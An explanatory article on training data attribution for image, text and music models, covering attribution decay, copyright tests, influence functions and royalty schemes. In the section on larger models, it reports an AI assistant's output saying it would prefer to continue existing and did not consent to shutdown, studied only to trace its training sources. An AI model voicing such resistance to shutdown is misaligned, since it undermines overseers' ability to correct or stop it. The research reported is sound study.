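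Kaptur also reports that on models trained on tens of thousands of images, the training image that looks most like an output is almost never the one whose removal changes that output most. This is further evidence against assigning credit by resemblance, but it is weaker than it seems, because when no removal has much effect, the largest effect may be barely larger than the rest.

Attribution results can look right without being accurate. In the preprint, a fast approximation of ablation gave far more convincing-looking results than the exact ablation it was meant to predict. For each of 1,024 generated digits, the researchers compared the eight most influential training images with the eight most similar. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 digits when they measured influence by exact ablation, 283 when they measured it by retraining, and 838 when they used the approximation.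 Chance alone would give about 159.

### From "no single work" to "no one"

Dai argues that a work did not affect an output if removing the work leaves the output unchanged. If this is true of every work, he sees little sense in attributing the output to any one of them. Dai is right if he means that no single work was necessary, but the works may still have contributed. Two works that can replace each other both score zero, as Ana's and Ben's foxes did.

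Such replacements become more common as a collection grows. Suppose that pictures come in 1,000 equally common kinds, and the model can draw each kind if it has seen at least one example. A picture then matters by itself only if it is the only one of its kind. In a collection of n pictures, the chance of that is

(1 − 1/1000)ⁿ⁻¹

which is 77 percent for 256 pictures, 37 percent for 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. Single removals stop mattering, yet the model depends on its examples as much as before, since removing every picture of a kind would still make it unable to draw that kind. Bai and Zhi express the general point by treating an item's value as a function of what else is in the collection, not as a fixed number.

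Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford themselves suspect redundancy causes the decay, and that they add that removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute. If they are right, a small radius reflects how many substitutes a work had rather than how much the model learned from works of that kind.

One of their checks might seem to answer this objection. A single image is a much smaller share of 160,000 than of 256, so they also kept the removed share constant, and the decay persisted. But it matters which images make up that share. Imagine a model that learns only the average brightness of its training pictures. Removing a share f of them changes what it learns by

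f ÷ (1 − f) × (average of all pictures − average of the removed pictures)

Suppose a collection of pictures has an average brightness of 100, and single pictures typically differ from that by 50. Removing a random 1 percent of the pictures changes the average by about 0.05 if the collection has 10,000 pictures and by about 0.005 if it has a million. If the removed 1 percent consists of night scenes with an average brightness of 50, the change is about 0.5 in both cases. The effect of a mixed group can therefore shrink as the collection grows, while the effect of a genre or movement making up a fixed share of it does not.

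Real models learn much more than an average. Even so, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) show in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that simple statistics shared by separate parts of a dataset predict much of what models trained on those parts will generate.

Dai accepts that training works matter collectively. When Yavuz asked whether the finding frees AI companies from responsibility, Dai replied that it was "trickier than that". He said that if every artist joined a class action and the company had to remove all the art, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". This weakens any claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not identify anyone to credit, because any model depends on its training data as a whole.

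The more useful measurement would be the smallest group of sources whose removal changes the generated picture. That group might be two illustrators, whom a company could name, or thousands of photographers. The preprint did not test removing several sources together, so its results do not distinguish these cases. Methods such as GUDA estimate the effect of removing a whole style, but someone has to choose the style first.

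The groups may be small. *STRIDE* (2026) found that most of the influence on an output came from a small fraction of the training examples. But it assumed that the effects of separate examples add up, which can miss substitutes like Ana and Ben. A few works can also account for most of the influence even when the total influence is tiny.

### What an unchanged picture proves in a copyright case

The preprint suggests that an output with no necessary source might fall outside existing copyright standards. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that a copyright plaintiff in the United States must prove both substantial similarity and access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. A company could argue that its model did not need access to the plaintiff's picture. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) had already developed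 a related idea, calling a model "near access-free" if its outputs are not much more likely than they would be from a model that never saw the work.

In the sharpest reply, which Cohen quotes, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* argues that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Even if Ben's drawing would have been enough to produce the fox, the model may still have learned from Ana's.

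A model's other sources may include copies of the plaintiff's own work. When Yavuz asked Dai about *A Bigger Splash*, David Hockney's 1967 painting of a swimming pool, Dai said that a model might still produce something like it if the training data contained traces of the painting. Yavuz adds that these traces could be parodies or glimpses in other pictures, and that they might remain after a company removed everything by Hockney. Cohen's test would remove them too, because it compares the model with one trained on nothing that "stems from" the copyrighted work. Hockney would then have a claim if the model could no longer produce a similar image without the parodies and other traces.

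Cohen calls a dataset "golden" if no two of its items derive from the same copyrighted work. Removing the one item derived from a work then removes all the expression taken from that work, so if the output stays the same without the item, that is good evidence that the model did not use the work. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless".

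Conversely, *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the kind of copying these sensitivity tests detect does not necessarily infringe copyright. The copied material may be only facts or ideas, which copyright does not protect.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. The Munich court used one in the GEMA case, where the lyrics were undisputedly in the training data and too long for the output to match by chance. But such evidence exists only when the output reproduces part of a work. An illustrator who says that a model learned from her work without copying it has no long match to show, so attribution decay threatens a duty to credit influence more than it threatens ordinary copyright.

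### How far the finding reaches

Companies generally do not build their image models as ensembles of this kind, and averaging may itself weaken a single work's effect. When half the components have seen a drawing, the full prediction is the average of the two halves, so switching off one half moves the prediction by only half the difference between them. An ordinary model does not dilute what it learned through this averaging. The decay also appeared in the retrained models, so it is not just a product of ensembles, but according to Kaptur those models were trained on small sets of handwritten digits.

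MIT says the ensembles' pictures looked about as good as those from 24 conventional models, but that the ensembles did poorly with little data. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the preprint's ensemble for the 744 artists scored 9.9, compared with 7.3 for a single model.

Independent evidence from ordinary models supports the same conclusion. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) compares two models trained on sets of face photographs with no photograph in common. When trained on 100 photographs or fewer, each model reproduced its own training pictures. With about 100,000 each, the two models turned the same random noise into nearly identical new faces. Replacing the whole training set is a more drastic test than removing one artist. But each model still learned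 to draw faces from its own photographs, so an unchanged output is poor evidence that nobody contributed.

Some of the similarity between pictures comes from the noise used to make them. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, used the same models, which add fresh noise at each step of making a picture. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity of pictures from two runs was 0.91 when the runs shared that noise and 0.02 when they didn't. Sharing the noise also gave very similar pictures from two models trained on only 500 butterflies each. Dai and Gifford had to keep the noise the same to make a fair comparison, and they did so at every training-set size, so noise cannot explain the decay. But if their models behave similarly, the shared noise may be partly why a picture hardly changes.

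Separately trained models also agree less on fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared how pairs of models removed the last traces of noise. Even when each model was trained on 10,000 or more images, the similarity of their corrections fell as low as 0.55 to 0.60. If an artist's style lies in such details, a measure dominated by overall composition could miss it.

Memorized pictures are a clear exception to attribution decay. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that models trained on 300 or 3,000 faces blatantly copied them, but a model trained on the full collection did not. Large models still copy occasionally. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford put the rate for commercial models at roughly one near-copy per million pictures, so a service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies a day.

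Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* said that an output can look exactly like an artist's work and stay the same after that work is removed from the training data. As Kaptur points out, a model cannot render a specific painting it has no information about. The output would stay the same only if other copies or descriptions of the painting were still in the data.

This is also a problem for a safeguard that the study proposes. A company could generate many pictures, measure the radius of each and release only those below a threshold. Gifford told MIT that AI companies need to adopt such advances if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derivative. But if a famous photograph appears 5,000 times in the training data, removing one file will hardly change a perfect copy of it, and the filter would let the copy through. The company would have to find all 5,000 files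 and treat them as one source.

Prompts that name an artist should be tested separately. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that a company could remove all of Picasso's work and still get a picture that resembles a Picasso. That is plausible because so many other people have imitated him, but it is much less plausible for an illustrator whose name appears only in captions to her own drawings, since the model could not learn what her name means from anything else. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, estimate that about 20 percent of 372 prolific artists are at risk of having their style copied. The right experiment for these artists would remove their works and then request a picture in their style by name.

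MIT describes the question as open for language models. Text is highly redundant, and Yu and colleagues found that removing every sentence that stated a set of facts from the training data hardly reduced a model's ability to recall them. But distinctive lyrics and passages from novels clearly leave traces.

Exact tests on text take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 passages one at a time from a collection of only 1,024, which required 2,550 training runs because everything was repeated with 50 random seeds to average out chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows why this repetition matters. In a small network trained on data about concrete, removing one example had a real effect, but it was so much smaller than the differences between training runs that it appeared only in averages over a very large number of them.

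A study of language models would also have to measure the radius differently. Suppose that removing a poem from the training set lowers the probability of the word "lantern" from 60 to 55 percent. A program that always picks the most likely word would write the same sentence with or without the poem, so the radius of the finished text would be zero even though the poem made "lantern" more likely.

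## What traced influence shows about how models generalize

If no single work is necessary for an output, the model may have drawn on a few interchangeable works, or on thousands that each added very little. Researchers face a similar choice when explaining how models generalize, meaning how they handle questions their training data did not contain. A model might assemble its answer from a handful of passages it has in effect stored, or it might apply patterns learned from an enormous number of passages, most of them unrelated to the question. A duty to credit authors suits the first case much better.

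### Measuring how concentrated influence is

A faithful attribution method should give visibly different scores in the two cases. A simple way to compare them is the share of influence held by the ten highest-ranked items:

top-ten share = sum of the ten highest scores ÷ sum of all positive scores

Suppose a collection has five million passages, and the positive scores for one answer add up to 10. In the middle row of the table, a passage's score is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, so the hundredth passage scores a tenth as much as the first.

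| Distribution of the scores | Share held by the top ten | Share held by the top 1 percent (50,000 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages score 0.9 each, and the rest share what is left | 90% | 90% |
| Scores fall gradually with rank | 0.1% | 10% |
| Every passage has the same score | 0.0002% | 1% |

The most influential documents' share of the total influence can be low even when one author wrote everything that shaped the answer. If an answer comes from 1,000 equally influential copies of one poem, the top ten account for only 1 percent of the influence, so a company would have to count the copies as one source.

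Grosse and colleagues reported the second of these measures in 2023 for a model with 22 billion parameters. The top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the output. Influence was more concentrated than in the middle row, but 1 percent of the millions of passages scanned is still tens of thousands.

The individual scores were also small. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the output about a tenth more likely, and few passages scored that high. The paper plots scores for eight of its largest model's outputs, and no passage scored above 1 for any of them. If training had raised the logarithm of an output's probability by 40, a passage scoring 0.1 would account for one four-hundredth of the increase. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many passages together.

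### More abstract influence in larger models

The influential passages also changed with the size of the model. In one output, an AI assistant said that it would prefer to continue existing and did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, a highly ranked passage was a news report on Israeli coalition politics that happened to contain the words "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew has to leave the computer Hal behind, followed by a passage about a man dying of thirst in a desert. The top result of another search, which first narrowed the data by shared words, was an essay on chronic illness in which the writer's brain, stomach and bowels argue with one another.

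Other outputs followed the same pattern. For a school arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, the small model's list included a court opinion on whether the clips on an elevator hoist were safety devices, while the large model's list included a worked calculation about average numbers of friends. Grosse and colleagues also translated two outputs into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the originals had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. An English novelist's work could therefore affect a Korean answer even if the two share no words.

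In all six examples where the paper prints a score for both the smallest and the largest model, the largest model's score was lower, by a factor of 2 to 27. That fits the second picture, but it is rough evidence. The printed passages were not always the highest-ranked ones, because the researchers skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens. The skipped passages often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether they reflected errors or real influence. Leaving them out makes the printed lists look more sensible than the raw scores would.

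The abstraction was also limited by word order. For the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", rewordings kept their influence only if the name came after the office. When the name came first, the score fell as sharply as if the sentence had left out the office. An author who stated a fact in the reverse order could therefore get almost no credit for it. Grosse and colleagues caution that real training might connect the two orders in ways the influence function doesn't capture.

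### Documents that show a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall in Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They scored five million training documents for their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on short arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

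A document that influenced one slope calculation usually influenced others similarly, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, and so did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. For slope questions, many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or a few lines of code. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for the larger model on all 20 slope questions, but the researchers counted only eight different ones. A company that credited these documents would therefore name mostly the same authors for every slope calculation.

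For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being asked more obscure questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. These figures probably understate how well the method finds the source of a correct answer, because the models got half the factual questions wrong and the five million documents were only a sample of the training data. For the mathematical questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500, although the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems.

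So the models seem to have learned how to calculate instead of looking up stored results. Individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to how much information the answer contained. But on the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning, which complicates this interpretation. Both results can be true if, for example, the top ten documents contribute 2 out of 10 for a fact and 0.5 out of 2 for a calculation. Their share then rises from 20 to 25 percent while their influence falls by three-quarters. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence for facts across more documents. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated calculation was unrelated to the question.

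### What the influential sentences contained

Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences for each fact their Wikipedia model had learned. With K-FAC, 66 percent of these sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences with both halves are much rarer in the data, so they were probably still strongly overrepresented at 19 percent. Some of the rest expressed the same relation for something else, such as the capital of another country.

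About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which exaggerates the effect of a single name in so short a text. This does not explain all the single mentions. Many were among the sentences removed in the retraining test, so some may have helped the model learn the fact.

In the grammar tests, many sentences that lacked the pattern being tested contained something related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model prefer "The boy hurt himself".

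Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied this kind of help directly. (This is William Dai of Yale, not Zheng Dai, who studied image models.) For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, excluded those that contained the pattern, and called the top 60,000 of the rest indirect evidence. In one test pair, patients "who can sell some couch" had failed to investigate either "themselves" or "itself". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the right pronoun but lacks the clause that makes the test difficult.

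Sentences containing the pattern made up a median of only 5.7 percent of the top 60,000 before the researchers set them aside. The indirect evidence shared few extra words with the test sentences, but it was much closer to them in structure. For the 11 patterns where the researchers could measure this, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

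### Diffuse influence or a bad method

All these lists might be diffuse because the scores are bad. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed the familiar problems with the Hessian and unfinished training, but considered it a more fundamental problem that a model's parameters can change without changing its behavior.

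Errors distort the top-ten share in particular. Suppose one passage accounts for an answer, with a score of 1, and the other five million have no influence. If the method adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every score, the right passage still comes first by a wide margin. But the positive errors add up to about 2,000, so the top-ten share falls from 100 percent to about 0.05 percent. Grosse and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind and thought their figures might understate how concentrated influence was.

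Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The rankings from methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another. Some of these methods were never meant to estimate cause, so their disagreement does not prove that the gradient-based scores are wrong. But the researchers warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, and either side in a dispute over credit would be tempted to do so.

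Grosse and colleagues tested their method on six passages with obvious sources, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top 100 results for each contained nearly the same words. So the method can find copying, and its failure to find any behind ordinary answers is some evidence that those answers were not copied. The test does not show that the method can identify a few sources that the model has thoroughly reworded.

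Removing the influential items and retraining is a stronger test. If the scores are noise, removing the top-ranked sentences should do no more harm than removing a random group of similar ones. Dai and colleagues ran this test with their 60,000 indirect sentences for every pattern, on five models that differed only in their starting parameters. In all 75 comparisons, removing the influential group lowered accuracy more than removing the random group, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing one pattern's evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3.

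This is good evidence that the items on the lists influenced the models. Ruis and colleagues got a similar result on a smaller scale when they removed influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data. But Dai and colleagues' models had only 67 million parameters, and the test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used to calculate the scores. Nobody checked by hand whether the filters had missed examples of the pattern in the 60,000 sentences.

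The test removed all 60,000 sentences together, so a few hundred of them could have caused most of the loss. The researchers also tried a group of 20,000 but did not vary the size systematically. A fuller test would remove the top 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in turn and compare each removal with that of a matched random group. If removing ten sentences were enough to cause the loss, the company could name their authors. If the loss appeared only at 10,000, either the influence was diffuse or the first ten had substitutes further down the list, as Ben's fox was a substitute for Ana's.

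Ruis and colleagues also consider that their sample might have missed rare documents that the models relied on for reasoning, which is another way a concentrated source could escape notice. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were relevant and consistently influenced answers to similar questions, and because simple subtraction and multiplication are not rare in training data.

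### Tracing a concept instead of one output

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that tracing a single output favors training items that share its wording, even when the user wants to know where a general behavior came from. Their method first finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as flattery. If v is that direction and a(x) is the model's activity on input x, then

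strength of the concept = v · a(x)

where the dot stands for the same multiplication of two lists as in the influence formula. The method puts the gradient of this strength into the influence formula in place of the gradient of the output's error. The scores then estimate which training items made the concept stronger, whatever words the output used.

They tested it by fine-tuning models on data in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and trained again. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced "evil" answers, as judged by another language model, more than removing examples selected using ordinary influence functions did. A much simpler score, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, was about 20 times faster and often worked nearly as well.

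The method would better support a claim that a model learned parody from certain writers than a claim about who influenced a single parody. Somebody also has to choose which concept to trace. Tracing the parody in a generated poem would probably lead to different authors than tracing its sea imagery, and neither list would be wrong. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data, where the harmful examples were known, and not on the main training data, where most disputes over credit would arise.

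### Sources that no author would recognize

If the scores are right, a truthful credit on the assistant's reply about being shut down might name the person who wrote about chronic illness. She would have no reason to think her essay was a source, and she might reasonably object to being named. A reader who followed the credit would find nothing about AI. The same goes for whoever wrote the sentence about ESPN, or for a programmer whose code for calculating a slope helped a model with a child's homework.

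Quotations can make influence scores point to the wrong source, just as they do with exact matching. For the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top-ranked passage was a review that quoted Tolstoy's line while discussing another novel, *The Dinner*.

Some training data improves a model but has no writer to credit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and then learned language, code and mathematics better than they would have without it.

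A company also cannot easily shorten the list by naming only the top few. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the top-ranked item from a model's later training was irrelevant to the question. It scored only 0.029, while the relevant top items for two related models scored above 0.2. Requiring a minimum score would exclude some irrelevant items, but the essay on chronic illness might still qualify.

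A legislature could require a recognizable connection as well as measured influence. Authors would then not receive credits that make no sense to them, and readers could see why each name was there. But this would leave out most of the works from which a model learned to write, calculate or tell a joke, and the credits would again depend partly on resemblance.

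## Crediting and paying musicians by attribution score

A songwriter may accept that nobody can hear her influence on an AI-generated song if she is paid for it. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed dividing music royalties by estimated influence. SOCAN, the Canadian society that collects royalties for over 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced in July 2026 that it would explore this approach with the company Musical AI.

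### What SOCAN and Musical AI have agreed

SOCAN (2026) bases the agreement on two principles. AI companies should use music only if its creators have opted in, and creators must receive "credit and compensation" when their work influences an output. Musical AI's software analyzes an output and reports the influence of existing recordings and compositions separately, because different people often own the two. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) compares the report to a split sheet, the document in which co-writers record their shares of a song.

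Most of the arrangement is still a plan.

| Part of the arrangement | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| Software that reports influence on an output | Already exists |
| Test of the software on AI-generated music | Pilot planned |
| Opt-in tools for SOCAN's members | To be explored |
| Royalties for influence | No system yet |
| Names shown to listeners | A principle, without a scheme for carrying it out |

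According to SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*, the pilot will run the existing software on publicly available AI-generated music to find out whether the technology is "accurate and reliable enough" to support payment. SOCAN will ask for members' explicit permission before any test that uses their data.

SOCAN is right to treat accuracy as an open question, but this pilot may not answer it. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial music model was trained on, so the testers will usually have no correct answer to check the report against. Unless the model's developer cooperates, the software can't use the model's parameters and can only look for existing music that resembles the output. A better test would train a model on songs from volunteers, then retrain it without some of them.

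### What the services measure

Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* groups Sureel and Soundverse with Musical AI because all three promise to track influence through the model. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide instead divide money by each rightsholder's share of the training data, which requires no estimate of influence.

SOCAN's announcement gives no accuracy figure for Musical AI's reports. The academic tests described here evaluate research methods, not the products of Musical AI, Sureel or Soundverse. The industry also has doubts, and in September Schlinger (2026) announced in *Music Frontiers* a conference panel on whether anyone can trace AI songs to their sources at all.

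A service without access to the model has to rely on resemblance. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested this approach on music with known sources. They trained existing music models further on a few clips by one musician, generated new pieces, and searched for the original clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. With three clips per musician, the ten closest matches contained on average 30.5 percent of the right clips, or about one of the three. A company that divided a payment equally among the ten matches would have sent about nine-tenths of it to other people. Some of them may also have influenced the piece, since the models had already learned from large collections, but the test gives no evidence that they did.

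The search was better at finding the clips behind an instrument's sound (46.5 percent) than those behind a genre (10.1 percent). Across all the tests, it found 48.7 percent of the right clips for one music generator and 14.0 percent for another, so a service that publishes an accuracy figure should say which generator it tested.

Resemblance is still useful for predicting what listeners will notice. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) searched 5 million clips from the training data of VampNet, a music model, and validated its approach with a listening study. *AI-tribution* (2026) showed 26 people the training songs most similar to their generated music, which is close to what a public credit might look like. But the study used staged outputs, and a similar song may not have influenced the music, so its results are weak evidence that real credits would name the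 right musicians.

Neutune, a company in Seoul, records which music goes into each output instead of estimating it afterward. Users of its generator, MixAudio, supply recordings in place of a text prompt. A short recording sets the sound of each instrument, and an existing mix can set the harmony and tempo. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Neutune, tested whether these recordings shape the output. When they replaced the short recording with one from another track, the new output's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 that MixAudio normally reaches. When they replaced the mix, the harmony followed the new mix and the sound of the instrument hardly changed.

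Neutune's records identify music that affected the output, but they leave out the musicians whose work trained the model to make music. The company would have to pay them by another rule, such as in proportion to their share of the training data. Kim and colleagues think influence estimates are not yet reliable enough for royalties. They have a rival product to promote, but the academic evidence mostly supports their view.

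### Sony's study of a music model

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) at Sony studied a model they had trained themselves, an advantage most outside services lack. They trained it on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music, from a private collection. To trace a piece of music, they made a copy of the model unlearn it, then ranked the training tracks by how much worse the copy handled them.

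In the main test, the researchers made the model unlearn 40 varied training tracks, one at a time. The unlearned track's average rank among the 115,000 tracks was 1.0 with the best settings, but about 6,616 with one setting wrong. The training program pads short tracks with silence to about two minutes, and the researchers think the model had unlearned the silence more than the music. Serrà and colleagues later listed sensitivity to settings among the weaknesses of existing unlearning methods.

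Tracing a training track back to itself is the easiest case. Choi and colleagues compare it to a model generating an exact duplicate of a track it was trained on. They also chose the settings using the same 40 tracks, so the perfect result probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. For new music, they generated 16 tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods, finding correlations from 0.11 to 0.56. Nobody knew the true sources of these tracks, so the comparison cannot show which method, if any, was right.

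Public accounts of the study make stronger claims. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* presents unlearning as a way to trace the "creative DNA" of AI-generated songs. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony's technology could attribute, for example, 30 percent of a piece to the Beatles and 10 percent to Queen. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) points out that the study scored individual tracks and did not calculate artists' percentages. It also estimates that tracing one output costs about $250, for five hours on eight high-end processors, and the cost would rise with a larger training collection.

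### Tracks that score highly for every song

Another problem with influence scores for music is that some methods favor the same training tracks whatever the model generates. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) first examined a piano model for which retraining results were available. The linear datamodeling scores of four methods ranged from 0.089 to 0.318, where 1 would be perfect. The paper then applied several methods to a larger model that generates audio in three stages. For two combinations of method and stage, the average correlation between the scores for different outputs was above 0.99, so nearly the same tracks ranked highest for all 7,148 outputs.

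SOCAN could use its pilot to check whether different outputs get different influence reports, which requires neither retraining nor knowledge of the true sources. If a lullaby and a techno track get almost the same report, it reveals little about what shaped either one. Passing the check would not prove that a method is accurate, but on the piano model, the methods whose scores varied more between outputs also matched the results of retraining better.

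Some tracks may deserve high scores for everything, because they helped the model learn to make music in general. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, separated this kind of influence from the rest. They first put the scores for each output on a common scale, then split each track's score into

score = average over all outputs + extra for a group of outputs + remainder for one output

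Suppose a track scores 4, 2 and 3 for three songs, and there are no groups. Its average is 3, and the remainders are 1, −1 and 0. In the experiments on 480 outputs from each of four music models, the averages accounted for between 1 and 4 percent of the variation in TRAK's scores, and 65 percent of the variation in TracIn's scores on one model. Chance would give about 0.2 percent.

The researchers then removed the 10% of training clips with the highest average scores and retrained the models. For every model and both methods tested, this made the outputs less likely, on average, than removing random clips did. The high-scoring clips had therefore contributed to the outputs, so there is some justification for paying for them. But if a company printed credits from the unsplit scores, the same musicians could appear on every song. A fairer scheme would put the money for general influence into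 a common pool and use only the rest of each score to decide whom to name on a particular song.

Among the groups in the middle, two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance. The groups therefore did not correspond to genres, and a credit such as "influenced by folk music" would poorly summarize what these scores measure.

### Why payments tolerate errors better than credits

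Random errors in a musician's payments partly cancel over many songs, but wrongly leaving the musician's name off one song does not correct a false credit on another. Listeners also see the credits for one song at a time, so they can't average out the errors.

Payment errors may still cancel too slowly for obscure musicians. Suppose the estimated share for each output is typically off by half a percentage point. Over 10,000 outputs, the average is off by about 0.005 percentage points. That hardly matters to a star whose true share is 1 percent, but it is half of what a musician with a true share of 0.01 percent is owed. Reducing her error to 5 percent of what she is owed would take a million outputs.

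Random errors can also turn into a bias, because payments cannot be negative. Suppose that one track in a catalog of 1,000 is responsible for every output and scores 1. The other 999 should score 0, but random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 push about half of them above zero for each output. If the company sets negative scores to zero for every output, the positive errors add up to about 4 per output. The responsible track then gets only a fifth of the money, however many outputs the company scores, and someone who uploaded 500 of the irrelevant tracks gets two-fifths. If the company instead averaged the scores over 10,000 outputs before removing the negative ones, the responsible track would get about 96 percent.

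Resemblance scores are also likely to favor famous or heavily duplicated works, and averaging cannot remove this bias. A hit that many musicians have imitated will resemble many outputs, even those that owe more to the imitators. If the catalog has 100 copies of the hit, scoring each file by resemblance may lead to 100 payments for it, while scoring by leave-one-out influence may lead to none, as with Ana's and Ben's foxes. Treating all the copies as one source reduces both errors. Writing as a music publisher, Corton makes a related complaint in *What does an attribution engine actually do?* that simple similarity methods "reward quantity over quality" and undervalue a standout song that appears only rarely.

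Payments are also cheaper to calculate than credits. A company can trace a random sample of outputs and use the results to divide the whole pool, but it has to trace every song to credit musicians on each one. At $250 per song, tracing a sample of 10,000 would cost $2.5 million, while tracing all the output of a service that generated a million songs would cost $250 million.

Musicians who opt in can agree to an imperfect formula. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, calls the tools for paying artists "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint but adds that this may not matter. Under a license it need not, because the parties can base payment on dataset share or a rough influence score without deciding whether an output infringes anything. They still have to trust whoever calculates the score. Corton wants organizations with no ties to AI platforms or rightsholders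 to calculate it, but Water & Music reports that the attribution companies are also brokering licenses between the two.

A license cannot make a public credit accurate, and listeners have not agreed to accept approximate credits. A society like SOCAN could instead send each member a private statement listing the outputs on which her songs scored highly. She could see where her work may have had an effect and dispute the payment, without being publicly credited for songs she may not have influenced.

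## Setting a threshold for naming an author

A private royalty statement can list a musician's share as uncertain, but a public credit either includes her name or leaves it out. Influence methods give every work in the training data a score, however small, so somebody has to decide how far down the ranked list to credit authors.

### Four right names among a thousand

Suppose a company trained a model on works by one million authors, and five of them influenced a poem the model generated. The company's test detects 80 percent of true sources and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other authors. It would flag four of the five, along with about 1,000 authors who didn't influence the poem, so only four of the roughly 1,004 names in the credit would be correct.

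These figures are illustrative, as are the others in the table, which keeps everything the same except the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Wrong names | Right names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 in a million (0.0004%) | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 4 | 80% |

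Most of the names will be right only if the false-alarm rate is below 4 in a million, which is 250 times lower than the rate in the first row.

The test itself would not have to be 250 times better. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat influence as a statistical test. Imagine training a model many times with an author's works and many times without them, and recording how likely each version is to produce the poem. If both sets of results form bell curves of the same width, the distance μ between their centers, in standard deviations, determines how well a test can tell them apart:

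μ = z(false-alarm rate) + z(miss rate)

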